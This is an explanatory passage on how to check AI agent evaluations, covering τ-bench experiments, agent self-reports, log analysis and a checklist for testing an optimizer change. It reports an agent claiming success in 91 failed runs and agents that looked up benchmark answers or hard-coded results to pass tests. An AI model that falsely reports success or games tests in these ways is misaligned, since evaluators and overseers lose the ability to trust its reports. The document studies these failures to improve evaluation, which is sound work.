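The full method found the weakness 64.6% of the time. When there was no weakness, it raised a false alarm in less than 2% of trials. If a setup has a 30% chance of such a weakness before the check, a report that finds no weakness lowers that chance to about 13%. Most misses happened in the confirmation step, where more tasks would probably help.

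The researchers then compared three ways of running an agent on 80 real tasks from τ-bench. On the first 40, a version with planning and checking beat the basic version by 3.75 percentage points. With two runs per task, that is a net difference of three runs out of 80. On the other 40 tasks, the two versions did equally well. Tests with a second model didn't confirm an improvement either.

The 64.6% figure doesn't apply to this experiment, which had less statistical power because it had only 40 tasks for confirmation. Xu and colleagues point out that "not confirmed" does not mean the setups are equivalent. They also use separate labels for claims that had too little suitable data or rested on an unstable pattern, so readers can see why a claim is missing.

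### What an agent's own report is worth

One developer ran a browser agent 160 times, using two models on four simple tasks, and checked the web page after each run. In 91 runs, the agent failed but reported success. It never reported failure, although five other runs reached the step limit without a conclusion.

If an agent reports success every time it finishes, its report does not help determine whether the work succeeded, and neither would a more confident report. A saved copy of the final page would help.

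These results cover two models, and one person wrote, ran and checked the whole test. Both models passed the login task every time, but on two other tasks they failed in 77 of 80 runs. Such a high failure rate could mean that the tasks were hard or ambiguous, or that the developer's check was wrong. Running a simple script known to complete each task would help tell these explanations apart.

When the developer deliberately ended the session halfway through the login task, one of the models did report the failure in 18 of 20 runs. This fits Kraishan's finding that agents detect explicit errors much more often than plausible wrong values. The 160-run test is therefore good evidence that an agent's report can be worthless on a particular task, but it doesn't show how often that happens with agents in general.

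The developer's analysis once had the same kind of fault. A script was supposed to check whether a pattern separated failures from successes, but it looked for the pattern only in failed runs, so it could only print 100%.

### What log reading finds

Logs record what an agent did, including steps that its final report leaves out. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and had language models search some of the logs for problems. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online, and others had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. One agent program supplied with τ-bench contained examples from the benchmark. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs and dropped that program from their analysis.

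On three of the benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The obstacles didn't necessarily cause all those failures. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used logs to find problems in 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as unclear instructions and answers that broke the airline's rules. Across 13 agents, the average chance of solving a task in all five attempts was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the remaining 25 tasks.

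This doubling is about what we should expect from removing half the tasks when agents almost never pass them, and the two averages imply that the agents had scored under 2% on the removed tasks. The search started with tasks that almost every agent failed, so it was well suited to finding tasks that wrongly fail an agent, but much less suited to finding tasks that wrongly pass an agent that does nothing.

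Kirgis and colleagues respond to the objection that log reading can be expensive and needs AI judges, which can be unreliable too. They argue that looking for one behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few logs closely is often worth more than paying for extra runs. That is reasonable for a visible event such as a crash. But a judge can also wrongly report "no problem found", with no sign that it missed something. Kapoor and colleagues checked by hand a sample of the logs their judge had flagged, which shows how often its warnings were right but not how many problems it missed.

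*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a keyword search that missed some of a model's refusals. The model had scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking challenges, and reading the logs showed that it sometimes refused to continue. The researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few refusals, but reading more logs revealed others that used none of those words.

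They recommend reading logs of different lengths, from both successes and failures, including runs that finished suspiciously fast. In their example, they first removed empty and incomplete runs. That makes sense for studying how a model behaves, but anyone looking for silent failures should count those runs before removing them.

A person can also read the wrong log. Kwon at first concluded that the code-review system had lost 113 claims without recording what happened to them, but had not checked the file that contained the explanation. The reviewing models had failed, and for most of the claims the log included a note that an empty list meant "UNREVIEWED, not clean".

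That wording also helps with omissions, which attaching evidence to every claim does not reveal. A reviewer can make its report look more accurate by dropping every doubtful finding. The requester therefore needs a list of what the reviewer dropped or never examined, as well as evidence for what it kept.

### Does this change to the optimizer help?

Suppose a team wants to know whether a change to an optimizer lowers the loss of the small language model in Prime Intellect's experiments. The team first decides that an improvement of 0.002 would be worth having and plans to train each version with eight seeds. It also makes the same number of attempts to tune each version's settings. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work.

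1. Take one training step with the change and one without it, using the same seed, and compare the parameters. Repeat the unchanged step to see how much the results vary anyway. If the change makes no further difference, it may not be connected.
2. Read the log of a short run. It should show the intended settings and number of steps, with no errors.
3. Try the new optimizer on a simple problem with a known solution, as Kimi K3 did with SOAP. If it fails, look for a bug before rejecting the idea.
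4. If an agent is reviewing the code, plant a few honest-looking mistakes in a copy, such as a wrongly scaled row of numbers, and see whether the agent finds them.
5. Train the unchanged program once and check that it reaches its usual loss.
6. Train the unchanged program with all eight seeds. Then train a version with a handicap that earlier runs showed to cost about 0.004, and check that the comparison detects it.
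7. Train the changed version with eight seeds. Then remove the change, train once more and check that the loss returns to its usual range.
8. If a lot depends on the answer, ask someone else to write the change again from its description and repeat the comparison.

The handicap in step 6 is deliberately easier to detect than the improvement the team cares about. With eight seeds for each version, a working comparison would almost always detect a difference of 0.004 but would miss one of 0.002 about a fifth of the time. Passing this control shows that the comparison works, but the team needs the confidence interval to judge how precise it is.

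Suppose the changed version's average loss is 0.0003 lower. If single runs vary as much as in Prime Intellect's experiments, the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.0014 lower to 0.0008 higher. That rules out a difference of 0.002 in either direction. With only three seeds, the same average difference would give an interval from 0.0026 lower to 0.0020 higher, which still includes a worthwhile improvement.

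| What the team found | Wording it justifies |
|---|---|
| The program crashed, or the change was not connected | "We have not tested the change yet." |
| The unchanged program missed its usual loss | "Our setup has a fault, so we can't compare the versions yet." |
| The comparison missed the handicap | "Our comparison missed a known difference, so we can't draw a conclusion." |
| The interval includes both zero and an improvement of 0.002 | "We can't tell whether the change helps." |
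| The interval stays within 0.002 of zero | "At the settings we tried, any difference is smaller than 0.002." |
| The whole interval shows a lower loss | "At the settings we tried, the change lowers the loss." |
| The whole interval shows a higher loss | "At the settings we tried, our version of the change raises the loss." |

The last three rows apply only if the earlier checks passed. Two of them can apply at once if the change lowers the loss too little to matter. Before writing "the idea doesn't work", the team would need to test a second implementation and a much wider range of settings, model sizes and training lengths.
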